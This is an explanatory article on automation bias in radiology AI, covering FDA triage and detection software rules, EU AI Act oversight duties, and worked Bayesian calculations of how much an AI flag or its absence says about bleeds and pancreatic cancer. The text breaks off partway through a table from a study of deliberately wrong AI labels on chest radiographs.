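# Automation bias and AI flags in radiology: how far a prompt to review a scan can stand in for a diagnosis

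## What an AI flag in radiology is and what it is authorised to do

An AI flag (or review prompt) is a mark or notification that software attaches to a medical scan, or to part of one, when it detects a possible finding that someone should look at. Hospitals use such software to identify conditions such as suspected strokes, brain bleeds and breast cancers. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Liz Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency authorised at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025.

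Taken literally, a flag is a request for attention, not a diagnosis. An unflagged case (a scan that the software processed without raising a flag) may still contain disease. Clinicians in a hurry may well treat a flag as a diagnosis, or its absence as an all-clear. Whether they are justified in doing so depends partly on what the software is for, which varies with where it is used in the workflow.

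### One head CT, from scanner to report

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden weakness down one side, the cause may be a bleed in the brain or a blocked artery. The team has to know which, because a drug that dissolves a clot will make a bleed worse. They order a plain CT of the head, which shows bleeding well, and often a CT angiogram, which uses dye in the bloodstream to make the arteries visible. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive, and the examination joins the worklist, the queue of scans for radiologists to read. A radiologist opens the examination, reads it and dictates a report.

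AI software can act as early as the worklist, the queue of scans waiting to be read. The software receives a copy of the images, and if its analysis suggests a bleed, it marks the examination in the worklist or moves it up. The FDA authorised CuraRad-ICH, triage software for bleeding on head CT, in April 2020 (FDA, 2020). Newer products flag other findings on the same plain scan. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage* describes one for brain tissue damaged by a lack of blood. Harrison.ai reports a sensitivity of 85.7% to 89.2% for it, depending on slice thickness. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy that republishes FDA records, lists a screening product that flags roughly 6% of mammograms in the radiologist's ordinary worklist.

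Vivek Bansal, a neuroradiologist interviewed in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, describes having perhaps 40 urgent examinations on his list at once and finds it very helpful when a tool picks out the one to open next. But moving one scan up the list moves others down, so a bleed the software missed may wait longer than it would have without the software.

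The flag can also go straight to somebody's phone. Brainomix 360 Triage LVO, authorised in September 2023, analyses CT angiograms for a large vessel occlusion (LVO), a blockage of one of the brain's major arteries. According to Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO*, the software alerts a neurovascular specialist through a mobile app or by email, which took between 86 and 178 seconds in testing. The specialist, who is often not a radiologist, can preview compressed images for information only, and must open the full images on a diagnostic viewer before making any decision about care. The scan keeps its usual place in the radiologist's queue.

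Once the radiologist has the scan open, a different kind of software can outline a region that may be abnormal, or score a region that the radiologist has picked out. Other software can run after the radiologist has signed the report, compare its own result with the text and prompt a second look where the two disagree. A flag at that stage comes too late to influence the first reading, although a radiologist who knows that the check is coming may read a little less carefully.

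### Triage, detection and diagnosis software

US regulation sorts these products by what they show. Carey lists the four classes that matter here, and the table sets out the differences.

| Type of software | What it shows | Who sees it | US regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification (CADt) | That a scan may contain a particular urgent finding, without a location | The radiologist choosing from the worklist, or a listed clinician by phone or email | 21 CFR 892.2080 |
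| Detection (CADe) | Marks on regions of the image | The radiologist reading the scan | 21 CFR 892.2070 |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | A score or category for a suspicious finding that the user has defined | The radiologist reading the scan | 21 CFR 892.2060 |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Marks, together with an assessment of what they contain | The radiologist reading the scan | 21 CFR 892.2090 |

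Triage software is the most restricted of these in what it may display. Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, it notifies "a designated list of clinicians" that time-sensitive images are available for review. It may not mark, highlight or direct attention to a specific location in the original image, or remove a scan from the reading queue. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry states that the device provides no information from its image analysis apart from triage and notification.

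A triage flag on our patient's angiogram is a prompt to look at the scan soon. A detection mark is a prompt to look at a particular place on a scan, and a diagnostic score gives some indication of how likely a finding is to be disease. Evidence about one of these may not apply to another. A reader who sees an outline around a faint shadow can check that shadow, whereas a reader who sees only a coloured dot in the worklist has to search the whole scan. According to Carey, the FDA similarly holds that evaluating a detection device requires different methods from evaluating a device that scores a finding the user has already chosen.

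### Accuracy, and two ways for a reader to go wrong

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well the software performs on its own. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it leaves unflagged. Brainomix tested its LVO software on 308 stored angiograms from 14 US hospitals and clinics, with neuroradiologists supplying the correct answers. Innolitics reports 90% sensitivity and 92.9% specificity, which means the software missed about 10 of every 100 scans that contained an occlusion and flagged about 7 of every 100 that did not. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 84.2% to 94.3%, so the true miss rate could plausibly be nearer 16 in 100. To pass the test, the software had to score above 80% on each measure.

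The chance that a flagged patient has an occlusion depends on prevalence, the share of examined scans that show the disease, as well as on these two numbers. Prevalence in a test set can differ greatly from prevalence in an ordinary week of emergency scans.

These figures describe software working alone, but a radiologist writes a report after seeing the software's output. Psychologists first studied people's responses to automation closely in the cockpit. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka examined how pilots used automated aids, and they gave the name automation bias to the habit of relying on the aid instead of looking for information oneself. This habit can lead a pilot to shut down a healthy engine because a warning system indicates a fire while the other instruments read normal, or to miss a real fault because no warning sounded.

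In radiology, automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to examine a scan less carefully because the software is there. A radiologist makes a commission error when a flag leads them to report disease that is absent, and an omission error when the lack of a flag leads them to miss disease.

The word "because" in both definitions means that the software must have caused the reader's error. Radiologists miss bleeds and occlusions without any software, so a missed occlusion on an unflagged scan cannot be called an omission error until someone shows that the same reader, or a comparable one, would have caught it unaided. That requires comparing readings with and without the software, and a count of the software's mistakes is not enough.

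### The FDA's letter on large vessel occlusion

LVO software is the case in which a regulator has publicly raised this concern. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers dated April 11, says it was issued because information from real-world use suggested that providers may not know what the devices are intended for. Use had been growing, which AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review* attributes partly to a 2020 decision by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to pay extra for AI-based detection of these strokes. The letter contains no count of incidents and describes no individual case, so it is good evidence that the agency saw a problem, but not of how common the problem was.

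Large vessel occlusion (LVO) triage software gives no diagnostic information, and under its instructions clinicians should not rely on it for any diagnostic decision. It also leaves every examination in the queue, so an imaging physician still interprets the unflagged ones to the usual standard of care. Software that misses one occlusion in ten is tolerable as a way of ordering the queue if someone reads every scan properly. If clinicians instead take the absence of an alert to mean that a scan is free of disease, they will miss strokes at the same rate as the software.

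An unflagged scan may still show an occlusion. The software may have missed it in an artery it was designed to assess, which is the kind of error sensitivity measures, or the occlusion may be in an artery the software doesn't cover. Brainomix's product covers the end of the internal carotid artery and M1, the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. The next segment, M2, is outside its intended use, so the lack of an alert on a specialist's phone is almost no evidence that M2 is clear. Bansal notes that newer tools do cover M2 and the first parts of the anterior and posterior cerebral arteries. Clinicians therefore need to know which product their hospital uses, and the FDA advises checking the labelling or asking the manufacturer.

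Bansal suggests that if trained specialists over-rely on such a device, it starts with good intentions under time pressure, because brain cells die by the minute. Tracing small vessels means scrolling up and down through many slices, which is hard to do on a smartphone in a bright room. Surgeons and neurologists who know the anatomy well may still look less closely at the CT images than at the images they take in the operating suite. This is one clinician's explanation rather than a measurement, but it places the risk with the person holding the phone, before the radiologist has reported.

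On July 26, 2023 the FDA updated the letter to cite a new study by Kunst and colleagues on how LVO triage software performs in real-world use, but left the recommendations unchanged. The FDA's page shows that the concern about providers' awareness dates from April 2022, and it describes the study as one of clinical performance. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices* instead presented the update as a new letter and attributed the concern to the study.

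### The US device class, and what the 2026 guidance changes

In January 2020, the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* put triage software into class II, the middle tier of US device regulation. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, still listed this classification in July 2026. A manufacturer usually gets clearance for such software through the 510(k) process, by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Brainomix used Viz LVO, an earlier LVO product, as its comparison.

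Class II devices must meet "special controls". For triage software, these include a detailed description of the algorithm, stand-alone performance results, enough test cases from important subgroups, and labelling that covers the intended patients, the training users need and the situations in which the device may fail. The manufacturer must also show that the device provides effective triage, and the regulation's example is improved time to review. This is the control most closely related to human behaviour, and it concerns speed. None of the controls requires the manufacturer to test whether radiologists report more false occlusions on flagged scans or miss more real ones on unflagged scans.

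Manufacturers have tried to loosen even these requirements. In October 2025 a petition on behalf of the company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt triage, detection and diagnosis software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The agency refused in a letter of April 1, 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* attributes the refusal to variable device performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The petition argued that radiologists readily detect changes in a device that affect safety, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA replied, in Carey's summary, that for an individual patient nobody may know whether the reader, the software and the true state of disease agree until the software's output has already led to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, telling a true flag from a false one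 may take a biopsy. The FDA's point seems right, and it weakens the assumption that a human in the loop will notice when the software is wrong.

The FDA also addresses automation bias in its guidance on clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) covers the version of January 6, 2026, which replaced one from 2022. The FDA (2026) reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. The guidance defines automation bias as over-reliance on a suggestion from an automated system and distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. It adds that the bias increases in urgent situations because the user lacks time to consider other information.

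The updated FDA guidance mostly leaves the rules for stroke alerts unchanged. It is non-binding and describes which decision-support software falls outside device regulation. Software that analyses medical images is still regulated as a device, including triage, detection and diagnosis products. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that he did not expect much effect on traditional radiology AI. The guidance matters more for prompts that come after the radiologist's report. A tool that works only from the written findings may avoid the device requirements, while one that also analyses the images remains a device.

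The FDA keeps urgent software under device regulation because it reasons that a clinician making a time-critical decision is unlikely to be able to check the basis of a recommendation independently. But the device class for urgent imaging software includes no test of whether clinicians do check.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law addresses the same problem through human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the provider of a "high-risk" system (here the manufacturer) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Under paragraph 4(b), they must also be able to keep in mind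 that people may trust the output too much or without thinking, a tendency the paragraph calls automation bias.

Most radiology AI counts as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI system is automatically high-risk if it is itself a medical device and EU device law requires an outside body to assess its conformity, and that diagnostic imaging software generally needs this assessment.

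The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on July 24, 2026, moved the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The date for medical devices had been August 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) also describes a grace period. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling that model without the new obligations unless its design changes significantly. A stroke-alert product already on the European market could therefore stay outside Article 14 well past 2028.

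It may also never apply to medical devices in quite this form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. A Commission proposal of December 2025 goes further. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that it would take medical devices out of the default scope of the high-risk requirements, unless a later Commission act put specific ones back. On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed a negotiating position that would remove the overlap with device law through rules tailored to medical AI, and asked that health institutions have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

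Even if Article 14 takes effect unchanged, its provision on automation bias only requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it. A hospital could meet this weak requirement with a paragraph in a manual and a training slide, and nobody would know whether its radiologists read scans any differently afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk itself. They also see a mismatch, because the duty falls mainly on the provider, while much of what produces the bias (workload, time pressure, screen setup) lies with the deployer, here the hospital.

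The tests described in the American file for Brainomix's software show the same gap. The software ran on stored scans, and neuroradiologists established the correct answers. This kind of test can measure how often the software is wrong, but not how a specialist responds to an alert on a normal scan or how carefully a radiologist reads an angiogram that triggered no alert.

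## What a flag says about the probability of disease

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software leaves unflagged. A radiologist reading a flagged scan knows only the flag, and so needs the precision, usually called the positive predictive value in medicine, which is the share of flagged cases that have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are free of it. Both predictive values also depend on prevalence, so a hospital cannot calculate them from sensitivity and specificity alone, and a manufacturer cannot give a single figure for either that holds in every hospital.

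### Bleeds on head CT, in counts

Kiefer, Kopp and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, tested bleed-detection software built into a CT scanner at the University Hospital Erlangen. They included consecutive emergency patients over five months. The radiologists wrote their reports without seeing the software's output. Two experienced colleagues later re-read every scan alongside the patient's records to determine the correct diagnosis. The software produced a result for 432 scans.

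| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 51 | 39 | 90 |
| Unflagged | 1 | 341 | 342 |
| Total | 52 | 380 | 432 |

The columns give the sensitivity (51 of 52, or 98.1%) and the specificity (341 of 380, or 89.7%). The rows give the precision (51 of 90, or 56.7%) and the negative predictive value (341 of 342, or 99.7%). The software missed only one bleed, which measured 4 by 2 mm, but 43% of its flags were wrong. Poor images explain little of this error rate. When Kiefer and colleagues excluded scans with marked motion or other artefacts, precision rose only to 58.2%, and excluding patients with old brain damage raised it to 59.4%.

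With $Se$ for sensitivity, $Sp$ for specificity and $P$ for prevalence, the same counting gives two general formulas, both forms of Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{Se \cdot P}{Se \cdot P + (1 - Sp)(1 - P)}$$

$$\text{negative predictive value} = \frac{Sp\,(1 - P)}{Sp\,(1 - P) + (1 - Se)\,P}$$

The prevalence in Erlangen was 12%. Suppose another hospital installs the same software and only 2% of its head CTs show a bleed. Out of 10,000 scans, 200 contain a bleed, and the software flags about 196 of them. It also flags 10.3% of the other 9,800, or about 1,006 scans. Precision is then 196 out of 1,202, or about 16%, with about five false flags for every true one. The software's error rates are the same as in Erlangen, but its precision is lower because there are far more scans without a bleed for each scan with one.

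The 16% is a rough figure. The 95% confidence interval for specificity in Erlangen runs from 86.7% to 92.8%, which alone would put precision at 2% prevalence between 13% and 22%. The calculation also assumes that accuracy carries over from one hospital to the next, and it often doesn't. Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) pooled 45 studies in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* and found that commercial products were about 8% less sensitive, in relative terms, in clinical use than in validation tests.

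### The same result in odds

Odds compare the number of patients who have a disease with the number who don't, so a probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{Se}{1 - Sp}$$

$$\text{odds after no flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1 - Se}{Sp}$$

The two fractions are likelihood ratios. Each divides the rate at which the software produces a given result on diseased scans by the rate on healthy ones. For the Erlangen software, the ratio for a flag is 98.1% divided by 10.3%, or about 9.6. Multiplying the starting odds of 52 to 380 by 9.6 gives 51 to 39, as in the table, and multiplying 2 to 98 by 9.6 gives the 16%.

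Odds make it easy to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the patient population. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) evaluated another bleed detector on 61,704 consecutive head CTs that radiologists had read remotely. Rad AI's *Enhancing Radiology Efficiency with AI*, a company blog post about the study, gives a sensitivity of 75.6%, a specificity of 92.1% and a precision of 21.1%. The likelihood ratio for a flag is about 9.6, the same as for the detector in Erlangen, so a flag from either product is equally strong evidence of a bleed. This detector's precision is far lower because bleeds were less common in the teleradiology scans, at only about 2.7% when calculated from the published figures.

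The two products differ in how much the absence of a flag lowers the odds of a bleed. In Erlangen, it divided the odds by about 47. In the teleradiology study, it divided them by less than 4, because the software missed a quarter of the bleeds. A department could therefore be right to take flags from both products equally seriously but wrong to find their unflagged scans equally reassuring.

The "odds before" can also come from the individual patient rather than a department's average, because a radiologist usually knows why the patient is being scanned. With a likelihood ratio of 9.6, a flag raises a 1% suspicion of bleeding to about 9%, a 10% suspicion to about 52%, and a 50% suspicion to about 91%. A flag should therefore leave the radiologist much more suspicious of bleeding in a patient with sudden weakness down one side than in one who bumped their head and feels fine.

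Alhasan and colleagues put precision at 49.6% to 60.8% in unselected emergency patients and at up to 89.1% in high-risk trauma patients. Their pooled sensitivity and specificity imply that around 8% of the unselected group had bleeds, so even in their low-prevalence scenario, bleeds are three times as common as in the teleradiology scans.

They also argue that where 35% to 37% of patients have a bleed, precision is high enough for doctors to begin urgent measures, such as drugs that reverse blood thinners, while they wait for the radiologist. That would make the flag a provisional diagnosis, which triage software is not authorised to give. It would also expose the 10% to 15% of flagged patients who have no bleed to a treatment they don't need.

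### Pancreatic cancer, where almost nobody scanned has the disease

Bleeds are fairly common among people who get an emergency head CT, but pancreatic cancer is rare among people who get a CT without being suspected of having it. Alibaba's research arm built PANDA to look for pancreatic tumours in this second group, using CT scans taken without injected dye, on which radiologists find the tumours very hard to see.

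In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) ran PANDA on stored scans from 16,420 consecutive patients at a Shanghai hospital. For ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common and deadliest form of the cancer, sensitivity was 95.5%, specificity was 99.8% and precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 56.0%. However, 44 of those patients had the cancer, about 1 in 370, which is a far higher rate than in the general population. Cao and colleagues assume 13 cases per 100,000 adults and a specificity of 99.9%. Under those assumptions, testing 100,000 people would produce about 11 true flags and 100 false ones, so only roughly 10% of flags would be correct.

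A hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, has since begun using PANDA. *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, a New York Times report by Wang, gives figures from a clinical trial that began there in November 2024. The software had analysed more than 180,000 abdominal or chest CTs and issued alerts for about 1,400 of them. Doctors decided that about 300 needed follow-up. They found about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 20 of them ductal adenocarcinomas.

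Precision in Ningbo was about 21% if a true flag is one that doctors thought worth following up, and about 1.7% if it is one that led to a cancer diagnosis. Someone deciding whether a specialist should look at flagged scans can reasonably use the first figure, although it depends on the judgement of doctors who already knew about the flag. A patient who has just heard that the software flagged their scan needs the second figure. For a patient whose doctor had reviewed the flag and called them in, the chance of cancer was about 24 in 300, or 8%.

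The cancer count may be too low. According to Wang, the hospital doesn't have enough staff to contact everyone who needs follow-up, and some patients may refuse to come because they suspect the hospital of trying to make money. Nobody has counted the cancers among the unflagged scans, so the Ningbo figures don't show the AI's sensitivity.

The false-positive rate in Ningbo is weak evidence that PANDA performs worse there than in the original paper. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI tool used to detect pancreatic cancer in routine CT scans*, calculates 6.1 false positives per 1,000 scans in Ningbo, compared with 1 per 1,000 in the paper, and calls this a significant increase. But the rate of 1 per 1,000 comes from an upgraded version of PANDA, which Cao and colleagues tested on 4,110 patients, and it excludes flags that turned out to show some other disease in or near the pancreas. With every false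 flag included, the original version had a specificity of 99.0% for detecting any pancreatic lesion, or about 10 false flags per 1,000 patients. Ningbo's rate, which corresponds to a specificity of about 99.4%, falls between these two. The hospital may also count false flags differently.

The rarity of cancer could explain the low precision without any decline in performance. Even if PANDA had missed no cancers in Ningbo, only 1 scan in 7,500 would have contained one. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of about 130, far higher than that of any bleed detector discussed so far, but the chance of cancer after a flag would still be under 2%.

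Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, told Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have gone through the fear of a cancer diagnosis and unnecessary tests before learning they were healthy. That description fits the roughly 276 people without cancer whom doctors picked out for follow-up, assuming the hospital reached most of them, but not the other 1,100, whose flags the doctors dismissed on review. The harm from a false flag depends on whether someone checks it before the patient hears about it.

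Goenka's own group has built REDMOD (the Radiomics-based Early Detection MODel) for an even harder task, finding signs of pancreatic cancer in tissue texture on scans where no tumour is visible yet. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, published in *Gut* in 2026, tested it on 493 patients, 63 of whom later developed the cancer. REDMOD detected 73.0% of those 63, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists detected 38.9%. REDMOD's specificity in that test was 81.1%, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*.

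Despite what the paper's title suggests, about 1 in 8 of the test patients went on to develop the cancer, and at that prevalence around 36% of flags would be correct. If the prevalence were 1 in 1,000, then among 100,000 patients REDMOD would flag 73 of the 100 with early cancer and about 18,900 of the 99,900 without it. About 0.4% of flags would then be correct, or one in every 260.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, because nobody proposes to use REDMOD on everyone. BMJ Group, which publishes *Gut*, describes the intended patients as people with unexpected weight loss and newly diagnosed diabetes, who are at higher risk. But REDMOD's likelihood ratio is about 3.9, so prevalence would have to be nearly 3% for one flag in ten to be correct. Goenka acknowledged to GI & Hepatology News that his group had not yet tested the model at the prevalence found among the patients it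 would be used on.

### What a high negative predictive value leaves out

People tend to trust unflagged scans when the negative predictive value is high, just as they doubt flags when precision is low. Alhasan and colleagues put the negative predictive value above 98% in typical emergency departments, so fewer than 2% of unflagged scans contain a bleed. They think this supports "confident deprioritization" of those scans while radiologists focus on flagged or complicated ones.

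Negative predictive value is high for any software when the disease is uncommon. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three bleed detectors on the same 3,902 emergency head CTs from a Stockholm hospital. Of these scans, 176 showed bleeds, a prevalence of 4.5%. Software that never flagged anything would miss all 176, and its negative predictive value would still be 95.5%. The last column of the table gives this baseline for each group of patients. AuntMinnie reported the results from the 3,017 emergency patients in the second row.

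| Software and setting | Prevalence | Share of bleeds missed | Negative predictive value | Same value if the software never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlangen, Kiefer and colleagues | 12.0% | 1.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| Emergency patients, AuntMinnie | 14.3% | 12.8% | 97.8% | 85.7% |
| Teleradiology study | about 2.7% | 24.4% | about 99.3% | about 97.3% |
| Stockholm, product A | 4.5% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 95.5% |
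| Stockholm, product B | 4.5% | 36.4% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Stockholm, product C (Aidoc) | 4.5% | 9.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

Product A missed 68 of the 176 bleeds and still meets the 98% standard. The teleradiology software missed nearly twice the share of bleeds that the software in the second row did, but its negative predictive value is higher. In a department where fewer than 2% of scans show a bleed, software that never flagged a scan would also meet the standard.

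It is better to judge an unflagged scan by how far the missing flag lowers the probability of a bleed. In Stockholm, 1 in 22 of all scans had a bleed, compared with 1 in 54 of those that product A left unflagged and about 1 in 218 of those that Aidoc's product left unflagged. The tenfold reduction with Aidoc's product is a good reason to read flagged scans first, but it doesn't mean that a radiologist can read unflagged scans less carefully.

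Järlevi and colleagues also give enough detail to estimate how many bleeds radiologists could miss by reading unflagged scans carelessly. The first radiologist to read each scan, working without AI, caught 10 of the 17 bleeds that Aidoc's product missed and 43 of the 64 that product B missed. A department risks missing bleeds like these if its readers relax when no flag appears.

The negative predictive values may be slightly too high. The Stockholm team did not re-examine the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three products had marked negative, so any bleed they all missed counts as a correct negative.

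### A flag on a scan the radiologist has read as negative

If a radiologist reads a scan and sees no bleed before learning that the software flagged it, the department's prevalence is no longer the right starting point, because most of the bleeds are already in the reports. In Stockholm the first reader, usually a trainee on call, reported a bleed on 173 scans and none on the other 3,729. Only 24 of those 3,729 contained one, a prevalence of 0.64% rather than the department's 4.5%.

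Multiplying these lower odds by the software's usual likelihood ratio would be correct if the software were equally likely to catch a bleed whether or not the radiologist had seen it. In Stockholm, the software was less likely to catch bleeds that the first reader had missed. Product B flagged 109 of the 152 bleeds that the reader had found (72%) but only 3 of the 24 that the reader had missed (13%). For Aidoc's product the figures were 93% and 71%. Järlevi and colleagues emphasise that people and software often make different mistakes, and Aidoc's results give that some support. But small, faint bleeds are hard for both, and product B caught very few that the reader had missed.

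The next table sets each product's false flags against the extra bleeds it would have found after the first reading.

| Product | False flags | Bleeds the first reader missed and the product flagged | False flags per extra bleed | Precision, all scans | Precision after a negative reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 3 or 6 | 35 or 18 | 50.7% | about 3% or 5% |
| B | 94 | 3 | 31 | 54.4% | about 3% |
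| C (Aidoc) | 39 | 17 | 2.3 | 80.3% | about 30% |

One table in the paper gives 3 extra bleeds for product A, but a total in another implies 6. The second figure seems more likely because, according to the text, the three products together flagged all 24 missed bleeds, and 3, 3 and 17 add up to only 23. The figures for false flags per extra bleed are upper limits, because the first reader wrongly reported a bleed on 21 scans, and any false flags on those scans should not be counted as flags after a negative reading.

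A radiologist who has read a scan as negative should therefore take a flag from Aidoc's product seriously and look again, since close to one in three of its flags on scans read as negative pointed to a real bleed. For product B, the figure was about one in thirty, even though more than half of all its flags were correct. A department that knew only the overall precision would badly misjudge how to treat these disagreements.

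In Stockholm a senior radiologist re-read every scan within a few days and found 16 of the 24 missed bleeds. Both readers missed the other 8, which at least one product flagged. Aidoc's product caught 6 of these, with up to 6.5 false flags for each one. A bleed that both readers missed could enter the study only if a product flagged it, so these figures don't show that AI finds everything two radiologists miss.

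The Erlangen study allows a similar estimate. Expert re-reading overturned four negative reports, and the software missed only one bleed in total, so it must have flagged at least three of those four scans. It also raised 39 false flags, or roughly 10 to 13 for each extra bleed. In the Shanghai test of PANDA, Cao and colleagues counted 26 pancreatic lesions that doctors had not detected at the patient's first visit and 156 false flags, or 6 per extra lesion. Half of the 26 were cysts, and only one was a ductal adenocarcinoma.

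Järlevi and colleagues calculate that adding Aidoc's product would raise the first reader's sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0%, about the same as the senior radiologist's, with no loss of specificity. This result, which they describe as an upper bound, assumes that the reader accepts every true flag and rejects every false one. Real readers won't manage that, and with product B they would have to reject about thirty flags for each one they accepted.

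Most of product A's false flags came from the falx, the membrane between the two halves of the brain, or from the large veins beside it. A radiologist who can see where the software has put its mark can recognise this and reject the flag at once. The average precision therefore understates the probability of disease for a flag on a suspicious shadow and overstates it for one on the falx. Product B's false flags were harder to reject, because the experts could find nothing on the image to explain 17 of them. Triage software of the American type may not mark a location, so the reader cannot use one to judge the flag.

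REDMOD is the extreme case because it is meant for scans that radiologists have read as negative, and the early cancers it is designed to detect show no visible mass even when an expert rereads the images. A second look therefore can't settle whether the flag is right. The patient would need closer surveillance, another kind of imaging or an endoscopic ultrasound with a tissue sample, and Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that nobody has yet defined how doctors should choose among these options.

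## How radiologists respond to false flags

Radiologists can't perfectly separate true flags from false ones, although Järlevi and colleagues assumed they could for their upper bound. They may accept a false flag, which leads to a commission error. They may also see so many false flags that they get into the habit of dismissing them, and then dismiss a true one. Guarding against one of these errors can make the other more likely. A radiologist who is told that four in five flags are wrong will probably accept fewer false flags, but may also examine the true ones less carefully.

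### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing while it is silent. A radiologist complies by treating a flag as a sign of disease, and relies on the software by searching an unflagged scan less carefully.

In theory, compliance should depend on an alarm's precision, and reliance on its negative predictive value. False alarms lower precision, so they should mainly reduce compliance. In this "cry wolf" effect, people would react more slowly to an alarm that is often wrong, or stop reacting. Misses should mainly reduce reliance.

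Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students, who used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one. Its precision was 56%, almost the same as that of the bleed detector in Erlangen. These students agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. Students whose alarm was never wrong agreed with 96% of its alarms, so the false alarms had barely reduced compliance with true ones. But failures happened on half of all trials, far more often than disease appears on most radiology worklists.

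The false alarms hurt other parts of the students' performance more. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm. They also tracked the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, even when their own alarm was silent, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. This checking was unnecessary because their alarm never missed a failure.

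In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler varied precision, the share of red cues that were correct. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, a task meant to resemble luggage screening, and saw a red or green cue before each image. Students relied on the green cues when 95% of red cues were correct but not when 75% were, although green cues were right 90% of the time in both conditions. Compliance, which means following the red cues, may be harder to reduce. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses reduced reliance sharply, while precision had to fall further before compliance fell.

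The theory is therefore only half right, because false alarms can reduce compliance, but in these experiments they clearly reduced reliance as well. This is partly good news for radiology, since readers who distrust the software's flags may also search unflagged scans more carefully, although this takes more time. However, the students in both experiments learned after every trial whether they had been right. Radiologists may wait days to find out whether a flag was false, or never find out, so they have much less chance to learn how far to trust the software.

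### Deliberately wrong results on chest radiographs

Researchers need the same radiologists to read the same images with and without a wrong AI result to see whether it can change a correct reading. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) did this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, using 90 frontal chest radiographs, half of them from patients with lung cancer. Six radiologists read all 90 four times, at least a month apart, and decided for each patient whether to recommend a follow-up CT.

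In the first session, the radiologists saw no AI results. In the other three, "Abnormal" or "Normal" appeared in the corner of each image and an experimenter read the result aloud. The radiologists thought they were helping to evaluate several AI programs, but there was no software. One of the researchers had chosen the labels and made 12 of them wrong, calling eight cancer-free patients abnormal and four patients with cancer normal. The labels were the same in all three sessions.

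The setting changed between sessions. In one, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI result would stay on record, and in another that it would be deleted. In the last, the result again stayed on record, and a box marked the suspicious region on every image labelled abnormal. The table gives the error rates on the 12 wrongly labelled cases, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Session | Follow-up CT recommended for cancer-free patients labelled "Abnormal" | No follow-up CT for patients with cancer labelled "Normal" |
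|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) |
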